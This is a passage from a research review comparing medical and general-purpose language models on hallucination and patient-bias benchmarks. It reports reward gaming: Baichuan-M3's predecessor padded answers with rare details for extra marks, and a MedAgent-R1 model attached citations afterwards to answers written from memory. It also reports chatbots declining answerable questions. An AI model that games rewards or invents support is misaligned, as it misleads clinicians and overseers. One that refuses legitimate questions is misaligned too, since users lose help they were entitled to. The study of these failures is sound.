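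The other rows suggest that model size and generation matter a great deal. MedGemma-27B did no better than MedGemma-4B on ordinary questions, but it answered 70% of the false-assumption questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for the smaller model. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 92% of them correctly, while Qwen2-VL-7B, a model of similar size from the previous generation, answered only 20%.

MedGemma-27B also did better than its overall score suggests. Cao and Peng ranked the ten models separately on each of the 20 combinations of image and question type, then compared the average ranks. MedGemma-27B was not significantly behind the leaders, Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o, but with only 20 combinations, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

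### Large gaps without any medical models

General-purpose models also differ widely from one another. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, tested six of them on 4,695 medical dialogues and questions about case reports, each containing a trap. One question asks for a tumour's "CRHI", an index that doesn't exist. In one dialogue, an assistant tells a user with severe chest pain and sweating that stress may be the cause, and the user then asks how best to rest. A good reply would correct the earlier advice and urge emergency care.

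Sixty physicians checked the traps and the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, failing 29.1% of the criteria, and Qwen3 235B did worst, failing 59.0%. This 30-point range is wider than the 25-point gap that Kim and colleagues found between their two groups, so their result could depend heavily on which general-purpose models they included.

The order also changed with the task. Claude Sonnet 4 was best on dialogues and Gemini 2.5 Pro was best on case reports. GPT-4.1 failed 35.7% of the criteria on dialogues and 53.3% on case reports. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the traps, and DeepSeek-R1, another of the ranked models, was the judge. Either role could have given a model an unfair advantage, so the exact order is uncertain.

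### Finding hallucinations in other answers

Developers can also use one model to check another's answers. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether medical and general-purpose models can tell hallucinated answers from correct ones, using 10,000 questions based on medical research papers. The researchers had a Qwen model write a hallucinated answer to each question and tried to select answers that would fool at least one of three other models.

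The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that the model caught. A perfect score is 1. The averages leave out GPT-4o, which is probably much larger than the medical models.

| Condition | General-purpose models | Medical models |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting text | 0.533 | 0.522 |
| With supporting text | 0.784 | 0.660 |
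| Hard cases, no supporting text | 0.412 | 0.449 |

These scores are low. If half the answers were hallucinated, a model that flagged every answer would score 0.667, which is higher than the medical models' average even with the supporting text. The general-purpose averages appear slightly wrong. The nine individual scores in the paper average 0.554 without the text and 0.789 with it, so the general-purpose models' lead is a little larger than the table shows.

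The medical models' lead on hard cases seems to come from how Pandit and colleagues defined "hard". A case counted as hard if it fooled all three of the models that helped select the answers, and those three are among the nine in the general-purpose average. The other six average 0.449, the same as the medical models.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that medical models gained less from the supporting text because they already had the relevant knowledge. If so, they should have outperformed general-purpose models without the text, but on average they didn't. Results also varied widely among the medical models. With the text, Med42's score rose from 0.416 to 0.797, while OpenBioLLM's fell from 0.484 to 0.424. UltraMedical scored higher than its closest general-purpose relative, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without the text (0.619 against 0.522) but slightly lower with it (0.773 against 0.797).

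When the researchers added "not sure" as an option, some general-purpose models used it often. GPT-4o gave a definite answer in only 34% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 28%, and both had higher F1 scores than without the option. The medical models BioMistral and OpenBioLLM gave a definite answer more than 99% of the time, and their scores hardly changed. But the general-purpose models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o mini also rarely chose "not sure", giving definite answers in about 98% of cases.

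MedHallu is also a weak guide to false medical claims. In 76% of cases, the planted error was a misreading of the question. In the paper's example, a question about whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis is answered with the statement that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function. This is true but irrelevant, so it is not a hallucination by this report's definition. Invented evidence, which could mislead a patient much more seriously, accounted for only 0.5% of the dataset.

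### Choosing a model from a ranking

A ranking of unrelated models can help a clinic choose a chatbot if the test resembles the clinic's own use, because the clinic doesn't need to know why one model hallucinates less than another. The clinic also needs results for the exact version and size it plans to buy, since MedGemma-4B could hallucinate at a very different rate from MedGemma-27B.

The best model can depend on the task. In tests by Warner and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on questions with a checkable answer but only eighth of 12 models on open-ended tasks. The medical model Baichuan-M3 ranked eighth on the checkable questions and third on the open-ended tasks, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. These rankings cover general medical ability, and hallucination tests are only one part of them. Newer general-purpose models have come out since, so a clinic would need to repeat the comparison.

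A developer deciding whether to pay for medical training still needs a comparison between a medical model and the base model it was trained from. Baichuan-M3 came third in the ranking, which looks less impressive given that its base model came fifth.

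## Experiments that train or restrict a chatbot for one task

Specialising a model reduces hallucination most clearly when developers reward it for making fewer false claims or give it documents that contain the answer. In one experiment, a factual reward roughly halved the share of false claims. In another, giving chatbots a single trusted website as their source almost eliminated hallucinations, but they then left half or more of the questions unanswered. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers made its explanations less reliable. There is little evidence that any of these gains extend to other tasks.

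### Training on cleaner examples

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model hallucinates less if its training examples contain fewer unsupported statements. The task was to turn doctors' hospital notes into plain-language summaries for patients. Two senior medical students compared 100 doctor-written summaries with one section of the notes and found 286 statements that the section did not support. Most of these were probably not mistakes, because the doctors could draw on other parts of the record. But a model trained on such summaries learns to add details missing from its source.

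The researchers trained one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the same summaries with the unsupported statements removed or replaced. On 20 new cases, the first copy averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary and the second averaged 1.55. Both left out about the same number of key facts, but the second used more medical jargon.

With so few cases, the difference of 1.05 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.4, by a rough calculation that ignores the pairing of cases. The researchers also did not test Llama 2 without this training, so the experiment compares better training data with worse and cannot show whether training itself reduces hallucinations. GPT-4 averaged only 0.45 hallucinations without seeing any examples, and it left out far fewer key facts.

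In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2025), Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 21,000 hospital discharge summaries, then wrote a separate program that compares each claim in a new summary with the patient's record. The program uses fixed rules instead of another chatbot. For example, it flags a summary that gives a creatinine level of 1.2 when the record has 2.1, or one that describes a patient as on a ventilator and breathing unaided at the same time.

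The program caught 69% of the unsupported claims in a test on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries. The published scores imply that it missed 288 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 502 supported ones, so about 43% of its flags were wrong. They also imply about nine unsupported claims per summary, which is hard to reconcile with the clinicians' judgement that 97 of the 104 summaries were consistent with the records.

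Zeba and colleagues write that their training reduced hallucinations, but they give no hallucination rate for Llama-3.1-8B without that training. Their results therefore show how well a program can detect hallucinations, not whether training prevents them. The program does not correct the errors it finds.

### How Baichuan-M3's factual reward works

The developers of the medical model Baichuan-M3 built fact-checking into training. Their previous model had earned rewards for meeting a list of criteria, and it learned to gain extra marks by adding rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of hallucination. For the new model, they added a reward for factual accuracy, which *Baichuan-M3* describes in detail. It has four steps:

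1. A small language model splits each answer into separate claims, about 47 on average. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the model replaces pronouns with the things they refer to.
2. An AI agent searches clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources, then labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain.
3. Software merges claims that mean the same thing. It gives more weight to claims that closely match a sentence in the answer, as a rough measure of their importance.
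4. The software calculates the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain. This share is the penalty, *F*.

The total reward is:

*R* = *T* − *λF*

*T* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer meets the other criteria. The multiplier *λ* is close to 0 when *T* is below 0.75 and close to 1 when *T* is above 0.95. For example, an answer with 10% of its claims, by weight, refuted or uncertain loses almost nothing if *T* is 0.70, but loses about 0.09 if *T* is 0.90, which leaves a total reward of about 0.81. The model therefore learns to give useful answers before the full penalty for false ones applies.

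With a simpler penalty on the share of false claims, the model could reduce its penalty by padding its answers with true but trivial statements or by saying very little. When the developers tried a simple penalty, hallucinations fell but the quality of the answers dropped sharply. With no penalty, quality improved but the hallucination rate rose to about 8%.

The checking system makes mistakes. The small model found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same answers. To save time, the system reused earlier verdicts for claims with similar wording, and late in training it did this for about 80% of claims. The developers acknowledge that it could confuse two claims that differ only in a drug's dose. They rely on merging and weighting claims to limit the effect of such errors.

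### What the reward changed

The developers compared Baichuan-M3 with a version trained without the factual reward. They used HealthBench-Hallu, their own test, which checks the individual claims in a model's answers to HealthBench conversations. The models could not look anything up.

| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
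| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The reward cut Baichuan-M3's refuted claims by 48% and its uncertain ones by 43%, but lowered its HealthBench score by 1.1 points. At about 47 claims per answer, refuted claims fell from roughly two per answer to one. This brought Baichuan-M3 about level with GPT-5.2, a strong general-purpose model of the time, which still had a slightly lower rate of refuted claims.

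HealthBench-Hallu also uses almost the same checking system as the training. In the test, GPT-5 extracts the claims and the agent runs a new search each time, which removes two sources of error. But if the agent still tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the model may have learned to make such claims, and the test would miss them.

To find the source of the remaining errors, the developers used knowledge probes, which test what a model has learned separately from what it writes in an answer. Supported claims matched what the model had learned 88.3% of the time. For refuted claims, the figure was 44.9%, and in those cases the model had learned something false and repeated it. The figure for refuted claims was lower before the factual reward, so the reward seems to have worked mainly by removing errors on facts that the model had learned correctly.

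Less than half of the refuted claims (44.9%) were honest errors, although the developers call the remaining errors "predominantly *honest errors*". Correcting these would require new information. The other refuted claims conflicted at least partly with what the model had learned, and better training might still prevent some of them without teaching the model new facts.

### When rewarding correct answers backfires

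A reward for correct answers can increase hallucination if it does not depend on the explanation. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search medical sources, list the evidence with citations and then answer a question. They first trained it on example searches and answers. They then rewarded one version for any correct answer, and another for a correct answer only if the documents it cited supported its claims.

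| Training | Correct answers | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Examples, then reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Examples, then reward for correct answers with evidence | 75.1% | 4.7% |

A claim counts as unsupported if it has no citation or the cited document does not back it up. Under the simple reward, the model learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends the right heart drug but writes that the drug cut cardiovascular events by 38%, when the trial found a 14% reduction. A doctor who relied on that explanation would overestimate the benefit.

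In the stricter version, a separate model estimates how likely each claim is to follow from the documents it cites. If any claim scores below a threshold, the answer gets no reward for being correct and receives a penalty. The model being trained also loses a little reward for each search, because otherwise it could cite many documents on the chance that one supports the claim.

The stricter reward did not reduce accuracy, but the model still answered fewer questions correctly than the larger GPT-4o, which got 84.3% right with the same search tools. GPT-5.5 judged whether the cited documents supported the claims, so this test is more independent of the training than HealthBench-Hallu. However, it does not measure whether the claims are true.

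Other developers have tried to stop models from exploiting a reward for factual accuracy. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which is not specific to medicine, gives no reward to an answer with any false information but allows the model to say it does not know. *G-CARL* (2026) describes a reward for explaining medical reports to patients. It combines the share of valid claims with a measure of coverage, using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. An answer with 90% valid claims but only 30% coverage would score 0.45, so the model gains little by making only safe claims.

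### Training and retrieval on the same model

Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) directly compared task training with retrieval in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in four forms: unmodified, trained on 450 questions and answers about recovery from surgery, connected to a 360-page collection of patient advice, and with both changes. Of the 150 test questions, 100 were routine, 20 were about emergencies and 30 were unrelated to surgery.

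Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer for hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). Three clinicians assessed whether the answers were correct, without knowing which version had produced them.

| | Unmodified | Trained | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hallucination score | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Correct answers about surgery (120 questions) | 85% | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Unrelated questions declined (30 questions) | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
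| Mean length in words | 562 | 105 | 113 | 145 |

All three modified versions had significantly lower hallucination scores than the unmodified model and did not differ significantly from one another. One clinician also scored the answers for hallucination and got almost the same averages. Only the version with both changes was significantly better than the unmodified model at answering surgery questions correctly.

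These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of training and retrieval. The modified versions had instructions to decline unrelated questions, while the unmodified model received only the question. The set that Prabha and colleagues used to choose their settings also contained the same 30 unrelated questions and 20 emergencies, word for word.

The unrelated questions alone could account for much of the gap in hallucination scores. Suppose the unmodified model scored 5 on all 30 of them and the modified versions scored 1. The averages for the other 120 questions would then be about 1.6 for the unmodified model, 1.4 for the trained one, 1.5 with retrieval and 1.3 with both. These remaining differences would be small, and they could partly reflect length, since the unmodified model's answers were four to five times as long as the others' and so had more room for errors.

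Shorter answers were not easier to read. On the routine questions, the trained version's answers were at a US school grade level of 11.5 and the retrieval version's were at 12.2, compared with 10.5 for the unmodified model and the version with both changes. US health bodies recommend writing patient materials at a grade 6 to 8 level.

### Restricting a chatbot to one trusted website

Retrieval worked best when the documents were reliable and contained the answer. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) built six chatbots to answer cancer questions in Japanese. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with pages from the National Cancer Center's public information website, with Google search results, and with no documents.

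The researchers asked each chatbot 62 questions, half of which the website covered. The other half came from topics on a public question-and-answer site, such as which mushroom works best against cancer. One reviewer looked for hallucinations, which included unproven claims that could cause harm, and consulted an experienced cancer doctor about unclear cases.

| Chatbot | Questions answered | Hallucinations per question | Hallucinations per answer given |
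|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, cancer website | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, cancer website | 48% | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-4, Google | 48% | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 81% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5, no documents | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The chatbots restricted to the cancer website produced two hallucinations in 52 answers. They declined all 31 questions that the website did not cover.

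Web search helped much less than the rates per question suggest. GPT-4's rate fell from 37% to 13%, but it also stopped answering about half the questions. Among the answers it gave, the rate was still 27%. (The study's abstract gives even lower rates for web search, 6% and 10%, but these cover only the half of the questions that the cancer website could answer.)

Web search may have made the answers worse on questions that the website did not cover. The two models hallucinated in 17 of 38 answers (45%) with Google results, compared with 21 of 62 (34%) without any documents. The difference could be due to chance, but a plausible explanation is that Japanese web pages about cancer treatment often contain misinformation, which a chatbot that answers from search results can repeat. When asked about mushrooms, both Google-based chatbots recommended turkey tail as effective against cancer, a claim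 without good evidence.

### How retrieval fails

Retrieval software usually converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A passage can be close in meaning and still lack the answer. When Prabha and colleagues gave this method more weight, the software sometimes fetched passages on related topics that were less clinically precise. They got better results by giving 60% of the weight to words that the question and passage share, because terms such as "drain output" have a specific meaning after surgery.

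The number of passages also matters. With 10 passages, the software sometimes missed the relevant instructions, and with 30 the prompt sometimes contained repetitive or conflicting advice. Prabha and colleagues settled on 20, but the best number could differ for another clinic's documents.

A model can also fail to use a good passage. GPT-4 declined to answer nine of the 31 questions that the cancer website covered, while GPT-3.5 declined only one of them with the same website and search system. GPT-4 therefore probably had the right pages in most cases and was too cautious, although Nishisako and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed them.

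Conflicts between a document and what the model has learned are harder to fix. The model may ignore the document and answer from memory, as Chen and colleagues found under the simple reward. Or it may rely on the document even when it is false, as MedGemma did when Ha and colleagues gave it abstracts with reversed findings. Training a model to follow its sources more closely reduces the risk of the first error but could increase that of the second. Such training is therefore safest when combined with carefully chosen documents.

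Retrieval adds little if the model already has the information it needs. In *Med-HEAL*, five models answered questions about hospital records that were already in the prompt. Adding a worked example from a similar patient improved accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes reduced it. The models did better when they first criticised their own answers and then used an example to rewrite the ones they judged faulty. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 85.9% for a small DeepSeek model, and rose significantly, by one or two points, for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. This method does not change the model's weights, so a developer could add it to an existing chatbot, but answers would be slower.

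### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Most of these experiments tested models on material very similar to what they were trained on. Prabha and colleagues found that their routine test questions resembled the training questions as closely as the training questions resembled one another. Their reference answers came from the same patient materials as the training examples and the retrieved documents. A hospital that gives different advice, for example about when to remove a dressing, might not see the same improvement.

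The best sign of a wider benefit comes from MedAgent-R1, the model Chen and colleagues trained with the stricter reward. They mainly measured unsupported claims on questions from medical exams and research papers, but they also report a gain of 13.2 points on the safety part of HealthBench, which uses open-ended conversations. This gain may not mean fewer hallucinations, since a model can give safer answers just by recommending a doctor more often. Still, a model that had only learned to format its citations would be unlikely to improve this much.

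Baichuan-M3's developers measured the effect of the factual reward on health conversations, using nearly the same checker as in training. They did not test whether the reward also reduced errors in other tasks, such as summarising a patient's record. Zeba and colleagues warn that their system is less reliable for rare cancers, transplant patients and children with metabolic disorders, where there is little training data and the checker has few rules.

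When a question falls outside its source, a restricted chatbot can avoid a false answer by declining, as the cancer website chatbots did, but it cannot give the patient a correct one. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot's answers changed with the patient's race, sex, income or language, so they provide no evidence that reducing hallucination also reduces social bias.

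## Tests of social bias in general and specialised models

Task training can make a model less sensitive to a patient's social group. In one study, details such as race or language changed a model's answers about three quarters less often after it was trained for triage. But in a study of two other clinical decisions, task training lowered fairness scores as often as it raised them. Medical models have mostly done badly on bias tests, although very few of these tests also included their base models.

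### How a counterfactual test works

Many counterfactual tests start with a case that mentions no social group, then add one detail, such as "uninsured". The clinical facts stay the same, so a different answer cannot be due to one group being sicker. It can still be due to chance, so testers need to repeat the prompt or use settings that always select the most probable answer.

The simplest measure is the share of answers that change when a detail about the patient is added, but it can hide unequal treatment. Suppose that adding "privately insured" makes the advice less urgent in 10 of 100 cases, and adding "uninsured" makes it more urgent in 10. Each detail changes 10% of the answers, but privately insured and uninsured patients get different advice in 10 to 20 cases. Testers also need to report the direction of each change and compare the groups with each other, as well as with the case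 that mentions no group.

### Bias in general-purpose models

The largest test of this kind is *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues. The version published in 2025 analysed more than 1.7 million answers from nine models to 1,000 emergency department cases, each presented in 32 variations. The models had to judge how urgent each case was, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment. Their answers varied with race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity in ways that had no medical justification.

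For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically appropriate. This figure compares the models' recommendations with the clinically appropriate rate, not with their recommendations for other patients. If a model recommends too many assessments for everyone, part of the excess is unrelated to identity.

Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) measured how models' recommendations differed between patients more directly in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*. They gave ten models 100 gastroenterology cases, each with one version that had no social label and 33 that had one. Mental health referrals again varied the most. Compared with the unlabelled version, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for a Black patient without housing, 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman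 and 1.49 times as high for a patient with a low income. If a model referred 20% of unlabelled patients, it would refer about 29% of patients at 1.63 times the odds. A language model wrote the cases, though two senior gastroenterologists checked them.

Newer general-purpose models are not necessarily fairer. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 social labels. GPT-5's decisions varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's, and it seemed to do worse on several measures. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so this result does not describe its current models.

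### When an answer is both biased and false

Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, looked at written answers as well as decisions. They worked with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health to write 38 prompts, 21 that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 17 that did not. Most of the prompts formed pairs, such as "Do lesbian women need Pap smears?" and "Do women need Pap smears?" Medically trained reviewers judged the answers of four general-purpose models from May 2024, without knowing which model produced each answer.

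The reviewers generally found bias in more answers when the prompt mentioned an identity, and they considered the bias more severe. The overall rates of inappropriate answers did not show this difference. Depending on the model, 43–62% of answers to prompts that mentioned an identity were inappropriate, compared with 47–65% of answers to prompts that did not. Inaccuracy was the most common problem in both sets, so the many errors unrelated to identity hid the difference in bias.

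Some answers were both biased and false. When asked whether the standard estimate of kidney function is accurate for a trans man, Claude 3 Haiku replied that phalloplasty, surgery to construct a penis, could affect the result. The surgery has no direct effect on the estimate. Given the notes of a man with a cough and a runny nose, the same model reasonably suggested considering COVID-19, but wrongly justified this partly by his "history of multiple male sexual partners".

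Claude 3 Haiku also declined to answer three of the 21 prompts that mentioned an identity and none of the others. With so few prompts, this could easily be chance. A larger test would be worthwhile, because a chatbot that declines to answer one group more often gives that group less help, even if it never tells them anything false.

Ignoring patients' identity would not fix all of these problems. For example, one patient with both male and female partners had had sex without a condom. None of the models suggested doxycycline, an antibiotic that can prevent some sexually transmitted infections after exposure. The evidence that it works comes from gay and bisexual men and trans women, so the patient's partners were a good clinical reason to offer it.

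### Medical models in CLINIC

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) is one of the early studies of bias in a medical model. It introduced EquityMedQA, a collection of medical questions designed to provoke biased answers, and used it to test Google's Med-PaLM 2. Such questions are useful for finding failures, but they cannot measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

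*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 medical and general-purpose models on a benchmark of the same name, which has 28,800 items in 15 languages and covers truthfulness, fairness, safety, robustness and privacy. Three of the models are medical: OpenBioLLM-8B, UltraMedical and MMed-Llama.

CLINIC has three fairness tests, none of them counterfactual. In the first, a model fills a blank in a medical sentence, and its score is the share of blanks it fills with a gender-neutral word such as "they". In the second, the model is asked to choose between patients, for instance whether a rich or a poor one gets the last ventilator, and its score is the share of choices it refuses to make. The third checks whether the model favours certain nationalities when it fills in a missing one.

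The table gives the average score for each group of models on the first two fairness tests and on an honesty test, which measures how often a model abstains when unsure. High-resource languages, such as English and Chinese, have much more text to train on than low-resource ones, such as Hausa and Nepali.

| Test and languages | Proprietary (3) | Large open (4) | Small open (3) | Medical (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
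| Gender-neutral words, high-resource | 51% | 36% | 36% | 31% |
| Gender-neutral words, low-resource | 36% | 19% | 27% | 21% |
| Refusals to choose between patients, high-resource | 61% | 48% | 43% | 36% |
| Refusals to choose between patients, low-resource | 56% | 40% | 39% | 26% |
| Abstentions when unsure, mid-resource | 89% | 87% | 79% | 41% |

The medical models had the lowest average in every row except one. They also showed the strongest preference for particular nationalities. Individual models did not always follow this pattern. For example, the general-purpose Qwen-2-1.5B used fewer gender-neutral words than any medical model in both high- and low-resource languages.

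The medical models rarely abstain, which could explain several of their low scores. A model that nearly always answers will choose between the rich and the poor patient, whether or not it would treat them differently in practice. The same tendency could explain their honesty scores, and why they resisted only about 39% of attempts to get unsafe advice in high-resource languages, compared with 66% for the proprietary models. Rarely abstaining also has an advantage, since the medical models refused at most 1% of legitimate questions in those languages. Earlier tests found a similar pattern in two of these models. UltraMedical was overconfident about medical terms, and OpenBioLLM almost never chose "not sure" when judging answers.

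The models' size may explain some of the other differences. When asked in high-resource languages about a drug approved in 2025, after their training, the medical models responded that they had no information about it 34% of the time, compared with 40% for the small general-purpose models and 92% for the proprietary ones. The medical models also did worse than the proprietary and large open models on the hallucination tests. Their results on privacy were mixed.

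Ghosh and colleagues did not test the base models from which the medical models were built, so CLINIC cannot show whether medical training caused the low scores. Results on the gender test also mean different things in different languages. Bengali and Swahili pronouns do not mark gender, so a neutral word in those languages gives little evidence about stereotypes.

### A model trained for triage

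The best evidence that specialising can reduce social bias comes from an October 2026 study by Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They tested models on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which hospitals use to sort emergency patients from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). They tested one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training it for this task.

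The researchers used 352 cases from a children's hospital. Each model assigned a level to the original case, then to versions with one added line, such as "Requires interpreter at triage". There were 39 possible lines, covering social details such as race, insurance and housing and other details such as how the patient arrived. The change in level is:

shift = level with the added line − level without it

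A positive number is an undertriage shift, meaning the model now treats the patient as less urgent, and a negative number is an overtriage shift. Both compare the model's new answer with its first answer, not with the correct one. If the added line moved the model from a wrong level 2 to the correct level 3, this would still count as an undertriage shift.

Training reduced the share of changed answers from 16.02% to 5.27% across all 39 lines. The share fell from 19.2% to 4.6% for race and language, and from 16.8% to 5.1% for insurance, income, neighbourhood and housing. The prompt had told every model to ignore these details, but this instruction, a form of restriction, did not stop the untrained model from using them. The researchers did not run the test without the instruction, so it may still have helped.

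The overall rates differ slightly from the averages of the detailed results, which are 19.7% before training and 6.0% after, but the reduction is about the same size in both.

### Differences between groups

Adding any line to a prompt can change a model's answer, even if the line has no social meaning. The untrained Qwen model changed its answer in 19% of cases when the added line said the patient spoke English, and in 16% when it said the patient was white. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with bias, so comparing opposite details is more informative. The table gives the share of cases in which each detail made the model's answer less or more urgent.

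| Added detail | Untrained: less urgent | Untrained: more urgent | Trained: less urgent | Trained: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| High-income area | 14.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
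| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |

The untrained model tended to treat patients as more urgent if they were homeless, poor or needed an interpreter, and as less urgent if they had stable housing, lived in a rich area or spoke English. Training removed most of these differences. Even before training, the model treated Black and white patients similarly, but it often changed its answer for both, so counting changes alone would have exaggerated its racial bias.

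Some differences remained after training. Commercial insurance made the trained model's answer less urgent in 7.7% of cases, compared with 4.0% for no insurance. Training also made one unwanted effect worse. When the added line said that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend, which does not change how ill the child is, the untrained model gave a less urgent answer in 7.1% of cases and the trained model in 10.5%.

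### Stable but wrong

Stability has to be read together with accuracy, because a model that put every patient in level 2 would never change its answer but would be useless for triage. The researchers had measured accuracy on almost the same cases in an earlier paper, *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The next table combines the two sets of results.

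| Model | Answers changed by race or language | Disagreement with the nurse's level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained for triage | 4.6% | 25.9% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B (medical) | 10.5% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 12.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.8% | 45.6% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
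| MedGemma-27B-Text (medical) | 71.7% | 50.0% |

Among the models without triage training, the two most stable were also the two least accurate. One of them, MedLLaMA2-7B, chose a more urgent level than the nurse in 81% of cases, so it was probably stable because it treated nearly everyone as an emergency. On a second set of cases from the ESI handbook, it was the most stable model, giving the same answer in 97.21% of the versions that mentioned race or language, compared with 96.49% for the trained Qwen model.

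The trained Qwen model was the most stable and the most accurate. The researchers checked that it had not simply learned to ignore added text. When they added that the patient was having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency in every case, compared with 86% of cases for the untrained model. When they added severe pain, it did so in 90% of cases, compared with 64%. The training therefore made the model more responsive to symptoms and less responsive to social details.

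The results for medical models are harder to interpret. MedGemma-27B-Text kept its answer in only 28% of the hospital cases that mentioned race or language, and in 25% of the handbook ones. In more than half of them, its answer moved by more than one level. These changes may reflect a general difficulty with the altered prompt rather than a reaction to race or language. Its results also conflict with each other. It changed its answer for about 71% of the demographic and socioeconomic lines, which made up 15 of the 39, so its overall rate should be at least 27%. But the paper reports an overall rate that high for only two models, MedGemma-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

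The researchers did not test Gemma 3, MedGemma's base model, so even a correct figure would not show what medical training had changed. They also did not test whether retrieval affects bias, though it did affect accuracy. Giving the trained Qwen model passages from the ESI handbook raised its disagreement with nurses from 26% to 66%, mostly because it overestimated how urgent patients' cases were. The same passages reduced GPT-4o's disagreement from 57% to 48%.

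### Nurses' decisions and the handbook cases

The Qwen model was trained on 117,247 hospital cases, each labelled with the triage level a nurse had chosen. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies that found differences in triage by sex, race, language and insurance, so these labels may contain the same disparities. The labels are also uncertain, since physicians who reviewed 100 of the test cases agreed with the nurse's level in 74. A model that matched the nurses perfectly would therefore repeat many decisions that physicians would dispute.

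The hospital's records had no separate fields for race, language or insurance, although nurses may have mentioned them in their notes. The model therefore had few chances to learn to give an uninsured child, for example, a lower priority. This could explain why it mostly ignored such details when the testers added them.

Bias can still enter indirectly. If nurses wrote shorter notes about children whose parents needed an interpreter, the model might learn to treat short notes as a sign of low urgency. Adding the line "Requires interpreter at triage" to a detailed note would not reveal this bias. Researchers would need to compare the model's errors for real patients from different groups, ideally judging those errors by what later happened to the patients. Aljohani and colleagues are developing a test based on patients' outcomes.

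The handbook cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the trained model had very probably already seen the right answers. The researchers describe these cases as an external test, but the training data included 245 handbook cases, and the test has exactly 245. The test is still useful for judging the other models. The hospital test is more reliable because its cases seem to be separate from the training data. The 117,247 training cases and the 353 that the team set aside for testing add up to 117,600, which is approximately the number of records in the full dataset.

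### Mixed results from light training

*mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) also compared models before and after task training, with less encouraging results. The researchers used US hospital records to create two yes-or-no tasks: whether an emergency patient needs immediate intervention, and whether a hospital patient should receive opioid painkillers. Each case had one version without race or gender and 12 versions that combined four racial groups with three gender categories (male, female and intersex). The researchers then trained four models with LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

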